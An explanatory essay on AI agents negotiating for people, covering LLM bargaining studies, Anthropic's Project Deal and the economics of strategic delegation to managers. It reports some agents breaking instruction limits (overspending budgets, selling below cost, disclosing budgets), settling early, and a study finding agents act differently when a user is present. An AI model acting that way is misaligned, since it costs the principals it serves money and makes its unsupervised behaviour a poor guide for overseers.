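In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a bargaining game in which the payoffs are known and theory predicts how rational players would behave. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. They have up to ten rounds, each round of delay makes a deal worth less, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent's prompt includes its profit formula and an instruction to reject any deal that would lose money, but no suggested strategy.

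Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium for games in which players update their beliefs about hidden information. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, they reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, before the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After the cost of delay, they captured 66.2% of that profit, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

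| Model tier | Joint profit captured, before delay | Joint profit captured, after delay | Average rounds | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The flagship models found better deals but took longer to reach them. The prompts included a penalty for delay in each agent's payoff, so these models had no overall advantage on the objective they were given.

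These percentages come close to measuring collective capability. If both sides insist on terms that would lose the other money, neither can get a worthwhile deal by changing only its own strategy, so failing to agree is a Nash equilibrium with a welfare of 0. The percentage of joint profit captured therefore shows how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents closed on average. Collective capability is how much of that gap they can be relied on to close, which would be lower.

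Even with a fixed objective, it can be hard to tell why an agent failed. Liang and Xu note that an agent may accept a loss-making deal because it miscalculated, failed to check the deal or ignored the instruction. They treat these causes as equivalent for the firm that uses the agent, but in a delegation game a miscalculation is a lack of capability, whereas an agent that cares more about closing a deal than about profit is misaligned. Miscalculation seems the more likely explanation for most of these deals. The buyer paid more than its expected revenue in 79% of them, and expected revenue is harder to work out than the seller's costs. Two older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of the loss-making deals.

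Models that were about equally efficient also divided the profit very differently. When flagship models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 38% of the profit with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini-3-Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. All three captured at least 98% of the joint profit before accounting for delay.

Distance from equilibrium also doesn't measure individual capability, which depends on how well an agent responds to what its opponent does. If the opponent departs from equilibrium, the best response may depart from it too. In negotiations between flagship models from different providers, Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 67% of the profit as buyer and 48% as seller. But its share as buyer was on average 21.5 percentage points above the equilibrium share, a larger departure than either of the other two models made. Measuring its individual capability would require trying other strategies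 against the same opponents.

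## Does a more capable agent get its principal a better result?

A house buyer's agent who earns a percentage of the sale price earns more when the buyer pays more. The better this agent is at pursuing their own interest, the more the house costs the buyer. Alignment and capability are independent by definition, but how capability affects the principal depends on alignment.

### When capability helps and when it hurts

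An agent's individual capability is the share it secures of the range between its worst and best available payoffs. If the principal's payoffs over the same options match the agent's, apart from scale, the principal gets the same share of their own range. If the two sets of payoffs are exactly opposite, the principal gets 1 minus that share, so an agent with a capability of 0.9 gets its principal 10% of their range, and a perfectly capable agent gets them the worst result available.

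Car 1 is in this position when car 2 takes the autobahn. Car 1 gets 3 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront, while its passenger gets 2 and 4. If car 1 tosses a coin, its capability is 0.5 and its passenger gets 3 on average. That average falls to 2.2 at a capability of 0.9 and to 2 at a capability of 1. When car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1's passenger gets 3 from either road, so car 1's capability makes no difference to the passenger. Car 1's alignment score is the same in both cases because it covers all four outcomes, but the effect of capability depends only on the options car 1 has at the time.

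Greater capability can also help up to a point and then do harm. Suppose a shopping assistant scores three cameras on quality alone, at 0, 1 and 2. Its user also cares about price and values the same cameras at 0, 10 and 4. An assistant that picks the second camera has a capability of 0.5, and its user gets a camera worth 10 to them. A perfectly capable assistant picks the third, which is worth only 4 to the user. Theorem 1 does not capture this interaction because it adds separate terms for misalignment and incapability. Greater capability therefore never raises the theorem's upper limit on the loss, although it can raise the loss itself.

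Even a perfectly aligned agent can lower the principals' welfare by becoming more capable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with x = 0.02, suppose both agents cooperate and agent 1 then switches to defecting. Agent 1's individual capability rises from 0 to 1 and its principal gains 0.01, but the other principal loses 0.99.

### Transfers and welfare losses

Whether a more capable agent helps its own principal is a separate question from whether it helps everyone. Most experiments on this subject involve buying and selling, where a simple calculation separates the two effects.

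Suppose a bicycle is worth $30 to its seller and $70 to a buyer. If they trade at a price p, the seller gains p − 30 and the buyer gains 70 − p, for a total of $40 whatever the price. If the seller's agent raises the price from $50 to $55, its principal gains $5 and the buyer loses $5. This transfer leaves total welfare unchanged if a dollar counts equally for both.

If the agents fail to agree, the pair loses the whole $40, which is a welfare loss. A deal can also cause a welfare loss. If the bicycle were worth only $20 to the buyer, selling it would destroy $10 of value, whatever the price.

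An agent can fail its principal without doing harm in this sense. If the seller's agent accepts $25, the seller loses $5, but the buyer gains $45, so the total is still $40. The low price reduces total welfare only if $5 matters more to the seller than to the buyer, as it may when the seller is poorer. A study that records only prices can show who gains from a better agent, but not whether the principals gain as a group.

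### When is a misaligned agent good enough?

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should hand a decision to an agent without knowing its beliefs or values for certain. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options it has access to. In the delegation game, capability includes accuracy but not reach, because the options are fixed in advance.

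The conditions under which a principal would trust an agent with any decision are very demanding. If the two share the same values, the principal must trust the agent's beliefs totally, meaning that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects any quantity to be at least t, the principal must also expect it to be at least t. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter, because the agent must share every preference between two acts that the principal would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

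Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less of the agent. Suppose the only decisions are bets on rain, and the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent always estimates 60% when rain is coming and 40% when it isn't, so its estimates lean in the right direction but are too cautious. Even so, the principal never does worse by delegating. When rain is coming, the agent would refuse to pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but the principal would have refused it too. At a price of $0.50, the agent buys exactly the tickets that will pay out.

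When an agent has better information than its principal but different values, the principal has to weigh one against the other. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. On her own she always opens it, because the average is 2. Her agent, Bob, learns one value that the box doesn't contain before he decides whether to open it. But opening it is worth either 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. If Bob shared Alice's payoffs, his information would raise her average to 2.33. With his own payoffs, he sometimes opens the box when leaving it shut would be better for Alice, and sometimes does the reverse. Her average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

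In a second example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it shut, because the average is −$12.50. Bob again rules out one value, and his attitude to risk differs from Alice's. He opens the box half the time, which brings Alice an average of $22.92, so she gains from delegating if his services are free.

The paper concludes that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50, but at that fee she would lose about $27 on average. The mistake comes from the score the paper uses to compare the two choices. In that score, the fee reduces what Alice gains from the boxes Bob opens, but raises the credit he gets for the boxes he leaves shut by the same amount.

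Delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has greater reach, even if it knows no more than the principal. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67, while Bob has access to these and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If every box is equally likely to come up, Alice gets 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 through Bob. She would still gain if he charged her any fee below 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues point out that greater reach can also make things much worse if it gives a misaligned agent access to worse options.

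These calculations count only Alice's payoffs, so her reason to delegate would be just as strong if the money in Bob's extra boxes was taken from someone else.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in a market for real goods. In December 2025 the AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's Claude agent. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, and their principals could not intervene.

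Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real only after they answered a survey about all four.

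The p-value in the table is the probability of an effect at least this large if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

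The price effects are large for a market where the median item cost $12 and the mean was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that it randomised the models but not which deals took place. If Opus agents picked better opportunities, the figures may overstate how much better they bargain over a given deal.

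These price effects are transfers between buyer and seller, and they almost cancel out when both use the better model. A seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gets $2.68 more per deal, and a buyer who switches pays $2.45 less. If both switch, the price rises by only $0.23. Suppose Opus costs each side an extra $1 per deal. Each side still gains by switching, whatever the other does, but if both switch, the seller ends up $0.77 worse off than with two Haiku agents and the buyer $1.23 worse off. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least if better agents don't also find better or additional deals.

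The figure of 2.07 extra deals compares Opus users with Haiku users in the same market, so it doesn't show whether better agents increase the total number of deals. An Opus agent may close a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have closed. Comparing whole markets avoids this problem. A blog post by dgallitelli, which draws on Anthropic's technical appendix, gives a total of 782 deals, of which 364 took place in the two mixed markets. That leaves 418 for the two all-Opus markets, or 15% more. One of these, the real market, had 186 deals, so the other must have had 232. With such a large difference between two markets that used the same model, four markets are too few to show whether better agents increase trade.

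More trade also raises welfare only if the goods go to people who value them more. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. This may well have been a harmful deal, since a second snowboard is usually worth less than the first. The agent had judged his taste correctly but did not know he already had that snowboard. In a delegation game, this lack of information counts as a shortfall in capability, but a stronger model alone would not have fixed it.

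People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what the Opus agent had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's results, a split that could easily arise by chance. A principal sees the finished deal but not the price another agent would have got, so satisfaction is a poor guide to an agent's capability.

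Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was also not significant.

### Which side gains more from a better model?

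Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models in simulated sales. They had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model faced every other as both buyer and seller. The researchers told both sides the retail price but told only the seller the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The main experiment used 50 products and allowed up to 30 rounds.

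All nine models are now old. The newest, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, date from spring 2025, and GPT-3.5 was already outdated then. The study's failure rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the kinds of failure it found are still worth testing for.

The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

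Zhu and colleagues also compared prices on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, sold to weaker buyers, they paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they received about 7% to 14% less than it did as a seller. (The paper says that these sellers "earn" less, but the percentages refer to the sale price. Their profits fell by a larger share, since their costs stayed the same.)

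Project Deal found no such asymmetry. Opus was worth $2.68 to a seller and $2.45 to a buyer. One possible reason the results differ is that sellers in the simulation had private information about costs, which a stronger model may use better.

Zhu and colleagues describe the negotiation as zero-sum because these price differences are transfers between buyer and seller, but this holds only if the two sides trade. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per completed sale but completed few sales, so it earned less in total than GPT-4.1, which earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

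A sale that falls through is a welfare loss only if the product is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. The experiment specified the buyer's budget but not the product's value to the buyer, so it can't measure this loss. When the budget was below cost, the seller could not make a valid sale without losing money, so walking away was correct.

Some agents made deals that their instructions ruled out. These are the rates for five of the models:

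| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The two weakest models in the table broke both limits most often, which suggests a lack of capability, such as losing track of the numbers. But bargaining skill doesn't fully explain the differences, because o3 was the best negotiator overall and still exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. As with the loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's experiment, the final price alone doesn't show whether an agent miscalculated or gave too much weight to closing the deal. A broken limit also doesn't prove a welfare loss. Overspending may leave a buyer unable to pay the rent, but the sale still creates value if the product is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

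Some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget to the seller, which then based its price on that figure. Their instructions told them not to reveal it unless necessary. The agents may well have been trying to get a low price but lacked the capability to foresee how the seller would use the information.

Settling too early looks more like misalignment. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller for buyers with the largest budgets than for those with the smallest. If a model can bargain harder but stops as soon as the price is within budget, it is pursuing an acceptable price when its instructions asked for the lowest one. Part of the gap in discounts is automatic, however, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make a valid purchase without a discount.

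### How much depends on the instructions?

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, kept the goal the same and varied the people who wrote the instructions. Each participant wrote one strategy for an agent selling a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent buying it. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between split a $4,000 gain between them. Participants' bonuses depended on how much their agents won, and they could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked.

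Bronevetsky's *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, reports that differences between the people behind the agents accounted for 73% of the variation in results. If the instructions made no difference, results would vary only because of the model's randomness. Characteristics the researchers measured, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. These figures overlap because a person's characteristics can affect what they write, so they can't be added.

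Another group of participants negotiated over the same car themselves, and their most common outcome was an equal split of the gain. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, published by a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that about 35% of the human deals were equal splits, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. It also found that women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained in person, while their agents did better than men's. The agents were not told who had written their instructions.

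In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas and colleagues call the skill behind these differences machine fluency, which they define as the ability to instruct an agent so that it aligns with one's objective. In the delegation game, poor instructions can reduce either alignment or capability. Suppose a seller tells the agent never to accept less than $20,000, and the buyer's final offer is $19,500. An obedient agent turns it down, and the seller loses $1,500. Here the instructions reduce alignment, because they give the agent the wrong preferences. If the seller instead asks for as much money as possible but adds bad bargaining advice, the agent has the right goal and pursues it badly.

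The researchers knew what the car was worth to each side, so they could detect both transfers and welfare losses. Rigid limits cause a transfer if they help one side get a better price, and a loss of $4,000 if the two sides' limits rule out every deal. According to eLLMo, the 73% figure refers to how the agents divided the gain, so it mainly reflects transfers.

These results seem to contradict Project Deal, where aggressive instructions had no clear effect, and Anthropic acknowledges the tension. But Project Deal tested only how aggressive the instructions were, which Claude judged by reading the interviews. Two people who both asked for tough bargaining could have given instructions that were otherwise very different. The interview may also have reduced differences in skill, because Claude asked the questions and participants did not have to write a strategy themselves.

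Project Deal's estimate for aggressive buyers is also imprecise. They paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. This range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. The experiment therefore shows only that the benefit of a better model was easier to detect than the effect of tough instructions, not that the model matters more for buyers.

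The two studies also differ on how much a better model helps. According to a slide from Imas's talk, better models made "not much of a difference", whereas in Project Deal, Opus had a clear advantage over Haiku. The tasks may explain part of this, since the Camry agents only had to settle one price with one opponent, while the Project Deal agents also had to find trading partners among hundreds of listings. This can't explain all of it, because Opus agents also got better prices for the same items.

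In a large competition between AI negotiators, agents whose instructions emphasised warmth got better results than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) measured this emphasis by having GPT-4.5 score the instructions that people had submitted. The extra deals could benefit the other side as well, if both sides prefer them to walking away.

### Delegates, advisors and coaches

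In the experiments above, the principals either left everything to an agent or bargained for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* compares full delegation with two arrangements that leave the final decision to a person. In its experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had a private value for each colour and earned a bonus based on the value they gained through trading.

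Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. All three assistants ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so differences between the games did not come from the underlying model.

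The researchers knew the value of every chip, so they could calculate each group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible. A trade that only moved value between players did not change this share. Groups without AI averaged 0.537 in an earlier study. Access to a delegate raised the share by 0.084, compared with 0.026 for a coach and 0.006 for an advisor. The p-value for the delegate was 0.033, but it rose to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help, so the evidence that delegates increase the total gain is only suggestive. The groups without AI also came from a different study, although both studies used the same recruitment criteria and pay rates.

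The players nevertheless preferred the advisor. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no help. Nobody had told them that agents using this model outperformed people at the game.

The paper attributes this to people filtering out much of the benefit of the AI's proposals. In the advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created 3.20 units of value on average, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed without help. But players used the advisor for only 55% of their proposals, and they changed 29% of the recommendations they requested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of those who consulted the coach changed their proposal afterwards.

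This explanation is incomplete, because AI proposals created about as much value in the advisor games as in the delegate games, where the average was 3.29 units. The difference was larger for trades that players proposed themselves, which created 3.11 units in the delegate games. The researchers suggest that the delegates' offers improved trading for everyone. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study. But this result was not statistically significant either, and players chose whether to delegate, so good negotiators may have been more likely to do without help. The advisor and coach were also at a disadvantage because the model took about 10 seconds to respond and each proposal had a 60-second limit.

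Keeping a person involved may also change what the agent does. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) tested newer models in seven negotiation games and found that a user's presence changed the results most in simple bargaining over a price or a sum of money. Averaged over all seven games, the effect was large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear effect. For some models, then, an agent's results when it works alone may not reliably predict its results under supervision.

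Whether the players in the chip game were wrong to override the AI depends on what they wanted. *Choose Your Agent* points out that people often propose equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which can be a way to show fairness and build trust. The bonus depended only on chip value, so by that standard equal swaps wasted potential gains. But if the players cared about fairness for its own sake, a delegate that maximised chip value was not fully aligned with them, and the extra 0.084 overstates how much better off they were.

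## Why would anyone appoint an agent with different goals?

A principal may do better with an agent who has different goals, because other people will treat that agent differently. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer claims that $16,000 is their limit, the seller has no reason to believe it, since the buyer would still gain from buying at a higher price.

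Suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and no more, and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, they must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent's inability to pay more is a commitment, meaning a binding restriction on later choices that others can take into account.

An agent's own incentives can have the same effect as fixed instructions. An insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than the driver it represents, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) also gives harsher examples, such as handing prisoners to sadistic guards, whose threats are credible because they would be willing to carry them out.

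The book also contains a small game in which delegation changes the result. Column moves first and Row second. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, the second is Column's, and the number in brackets is the payoff of a delegate who could move in Row's place.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row or delegate plays i** | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
| **Row or delegate plays ii** | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

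If Row moves second, Row answers I with i and II with ii. Column gets 3 from I and 5 from II, so it picks II, and Row ends up with 1. Suppose a delegate who prefers i whatever Column does moves in Row's place. Column then gets 3 from I and only 2 from II, so it picks I, and Row gets 5. Even if the delegate's payoff of 2 came out of Row's 5, Row would keep 3.

This delegate's individual alignment with Row is only about 0.60 by Sourbut and colleagues' measure, using the Euclidean norm. A perfectly aligned delegate would play exactly as Row does and get Row a payoff of 1.

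When both sides appoint tough delegates, they can lose a deal that would have benefited both. If the house seller has also made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that AI bargaining agents could similarly create a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. They see this risk because people can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's.

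### Owners, managers and a sales bonus

In the 1980s, economists applied Schelling's idea to firms. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) considers a firm, A, deciding whether to enter a market where firm B has a monopoly. Entry is profitable for A only if B does not fight back. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so if B's managers care only about profit, A enters. If A knows that B's managers would rather fight, it stays out and B keeps its monopoly. B's owners then earn more because their managers do not care only about profit.

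*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) study firms that already compete. Each owner wants only profit and chooses what their manager will pursue. The managers then compete, each knowing the other's incentives.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output. Each manager chooses an output, q, to maximise the firm's profit plus a bonus of t per unit sold. Manager 1 therefore maximises

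(90 + t₁ − q₁ − q₂) q₁,

and the best reply to the other firm's output is q₁ = (90 + t₁ − q₂)/2. The same holds for manager 2, and solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (90 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3.

(The profits below leave out the managers' pay. Fershtman and Judd assume that an owner can adjust the fixed part of a manager's pay so that the total is just enough to keep the manager in the job. The bonus then changes what the manager does but not what the manager costs.)

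Without bonuses, each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each owner earns 30 × 30 = 900. Suppose only owner 1 offers a bonus of 18. If manager 2 kept making 30 units, manager 1 would make 39 and owner 1's profit would fall to 819. But manager 2 knows about the bonus, expects firm 1 to produce more, and cuts back. Firm 1 then makes 42 units and firm 2 makes 24, at a price of 34. Owner 1's profit rises to 1,008 only because manager 2 cuts production, and owner 2's profit falls to 576.

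Owner 2 can offer the same bonus. Each firm then makes 36 units, the price falls to 28, and each owner earns 648.

| | Owner 2 offers no bonus | Owner 2 offers 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 offers no bonus** | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| **Owner 1 offers 18** | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

The owners' choice of what kind of manager to appoint is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner earns more by offering the bonus, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither offered it.

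The result is the same if the owners can choose any bonus. Owner 1's profit is (90 + 2t₁ − t₂)(90 − t₁ − t₂)/9, which is highest when t₁ = (90 − t₂)/4. Owner 1's best reply is therefore 22.5 if owner 2 offers no bonus, and 18 if owner 2 offers 18. The only equilibrium is for both owners to offer 18.

In this equilibrium, an owner's profit would fall from 648 to 576 if that owner alone switched to a manager who maximised only profit. Better alignment would help the owners only if both managers changed together. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) makes the general point that a player who is the only one able to delegate strategically always gains, but all players may lose when everyone does it.

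Fershtman and Judd instead describe the incentives as a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. In this example, their equilibrium contract gives revenue a weight of 1.8 and profit a weight of −0.8. The manager therefore acts as if each unit cost −8 instead of 10, which is equivalent to receiving a bonus of 18 per unit. The weight on profit is negative because production costs are low compared with what buyers will pay.

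### The owners' loss is the buyers' gain

Buyers benefit from the owners' dilemma. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they actually pay. When the price falls from 40 to 28, they buy 72 units instead of 60, and their average gain per unit rises from 30 to 36.

| | No bonuses | Both offer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 28 |
| Total output | 60 | 72 |
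| Owners' combined profit | 1,800 | 1,296 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 2,592 |
| **Total** | **3,600** | **3,888** |

The owners lose 504 between them and buyers gain 792, so society as a whole gains 288. Welfare regret counts only the owners' loss, because the buyers are not principals in this game. The owners could earn at most 1,012.5 each, by making 45 units between them, and their regret, measured from that maximum, rises from 112.5 to 364.5.

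If one firm has lower costs, the bonuses also shift production towards it, which is a further gain in efficiency. For example, if firm 2's unit cost is 20 instead of 10, firm 1's share of total output rises from about 59% without bonuses to 65% in the equilibrium with them.

### Why price competition reverses the result

In the example above, a firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, meaning that when one side acts more aggressively, the other's best reply is to act less aggressively. Actions are strategic complements when the best reply is to act more aggressively too. Prices are usually strategic complements, because a firm whose rival cuts its price has reason to cut its own.

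Suppose the two firms now sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee, and compete on price. A unit still costs 10 to make. Firm 1 sells 76 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's, and the same formula applies to firm 2 with the prices swapped. If both managers maximise profit, each charges 32 and earns 968.

A sales bonus would now hurt the owner, because the manager would cut the price and the rival would follow. An owner does better by charging the manager for each unit sold, which makes the manager less eager to sell. In equilibrium this charge is 3.

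| | No charge | Only owner 1 charges 3 | Both charge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 32 | 33.6 | 34 |
| Firm 2's price | 32 | 32.4 | 34 |
| Owner 1's profit | 968 | 972 | 1,008 |
| Owner 2's profit | 968 | 1,004 | 1,008 |

Owner 1 gains from the charge only because firm 2 raises its price in response. If firm 2 had stayed at 32, owner 1's profit would have fallen to 963.5. Firm 2 gains even more than firm 1 because it faces a less aggressive competitor and has given up little. When both owners impose the charge, both are better off than they would be with managers who maximise profit, so there is no Prisoner's Dilemma. Buyers are worse off because they pay more and buy less.

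Sklivas also concludes that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms that compete on quantity move closer to perfect competition, and firms that compete on price move closer to collusion.

An owner therefore needs to know how the rival will react before choosing between an aggressive and a mild manager. Fershtman and Judd describe a mixed case in which one firm sets a price while the other, for technical reasons, fixes a quantity. One owner may then want a manager who produces too much, and the other a manager who produces too little.

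### What the rival must know, believe and do

The argument depends on the rival knowing the manager's incentives. If manager 2 hadn't known about firm 1's bonus and had kept making 30 units, owner 1 would have earned 819 instead of 1,008. Fershtman and Judd assume that the managers know each other's contracts, and argue that managers who compete repeatedly would eventually figure out those contracts. An owner also wants the rival to know, because a secret bonus distorts the manager's choices without changing the rival's.

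The rival must also believe that the incentives will last. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms seldom change their contracts. Merzoni considers this a strong requirement in many settings, because it binds an owner and a manager to a contract even when both want to change it. Each owner would be tempted to secretly restore ordinary profit incentives, and a rival who suspected this would have no reason to retreat.

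Finally, the rival must be able and willing to respond. Suppose owner 2 orders their manager to make 30 units, whatever happens. A bonus at firm 1 can't change that number, so owner 1 does best by producing 30 too, and each owner earns 900.

Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that if owners know market conditions in advance and can dictate output, this is also an equilibrium, and the more plausible one because both owners earn more. They respond that owners usually don't know how strong demand will be when they write the contract. Owners therefore want a manager who can adapt to demand, but a manager with that freedom will also react to the rival's incentives.

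The response also weakens as the number of competitors grows, because each firm has less influence on the others. In the same market with ten firms, the equilibrium bonus is about 8, and with 100 firms it is about 0.9. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it offers no bonus.

### Laboratory tests

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (2004), Huck, Müller and Normann tested the quantity duopoly with every quantity scaled down by a third. Seventy-two students in Berlin played owners and managers over 15 "years". At the start of each year, each owner chose between a plain profit contract and one with the equilibrium sales bonus, which was 12 in this scaled-down game. Both managers saw both contracts before choosing their outputs.

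The experiment had three versions, which differed in whether the same firms met every year and how often managers chose an output. Owners picked the bonus only 17.8%, 16.1% and 26.7% of the time in these versions, although the theory predicts they always would.

The managers' behaviour explains much of this. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager should have made 28 units and the other should have cut back to 16. Instead, managers with a bonus made between 23.9 and 26.3 units on average, and those without one made between 20.6 and 23.0. Because the managers without a bonus did not cut back enough, owners earned more by rejecting the bonus contract, whatever the other owner chose.

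Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their opponents and were willing to give up some pay to prevent it. Schelling's argument relies on an opponent who gives in when it is profitable, but these opponents often refused.

A later experiment, Potters and Yang's *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (2019), found more support. Its 180 participants played as principals and agents. Each principal chose a weight w between 0 and 2, and the agent's payoff was w times its own principal's payoff plus (1 − w) times the other principal's. A weight of 1 aligns the agent perfectly with its principal. A higher weight rewards the agent for hurting the other principal, and a lower one rewards the agent for helping.

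| | Predicted weight | Average weight chosen | Principals' payoff with aligned agents, in theory | Principals' predicted payoff | Principals' actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | 1.4 | 1.382 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Strategic complements | 0.6 | 1.186 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, principals made their agents more competitive, as predicted, and ended up worse off than they would have been in theory with aligned agents. With complements, they should have made their agents more cooperative, but about 60% of their choices did the opposite, and they missed nearly all of the predicted gain.

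One likely reason is that agents in the complements game already cooperated more than their incentives implied, so principals had less need to encourage it. When Potters and Yang recalculated the equilibrium using the agents' actual responses, the predicted weights became 1.16 for substitutes and 1.10 for complements. This makes the complements result less puzzling but weakens the apparent success for substitutes, where principals chose a higher weight than the agents' behaviour justified. Choices also varied widely around the average. With substitutes, the most common choice was 2, the most competitive weight available.

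### Evidence from executives' pay

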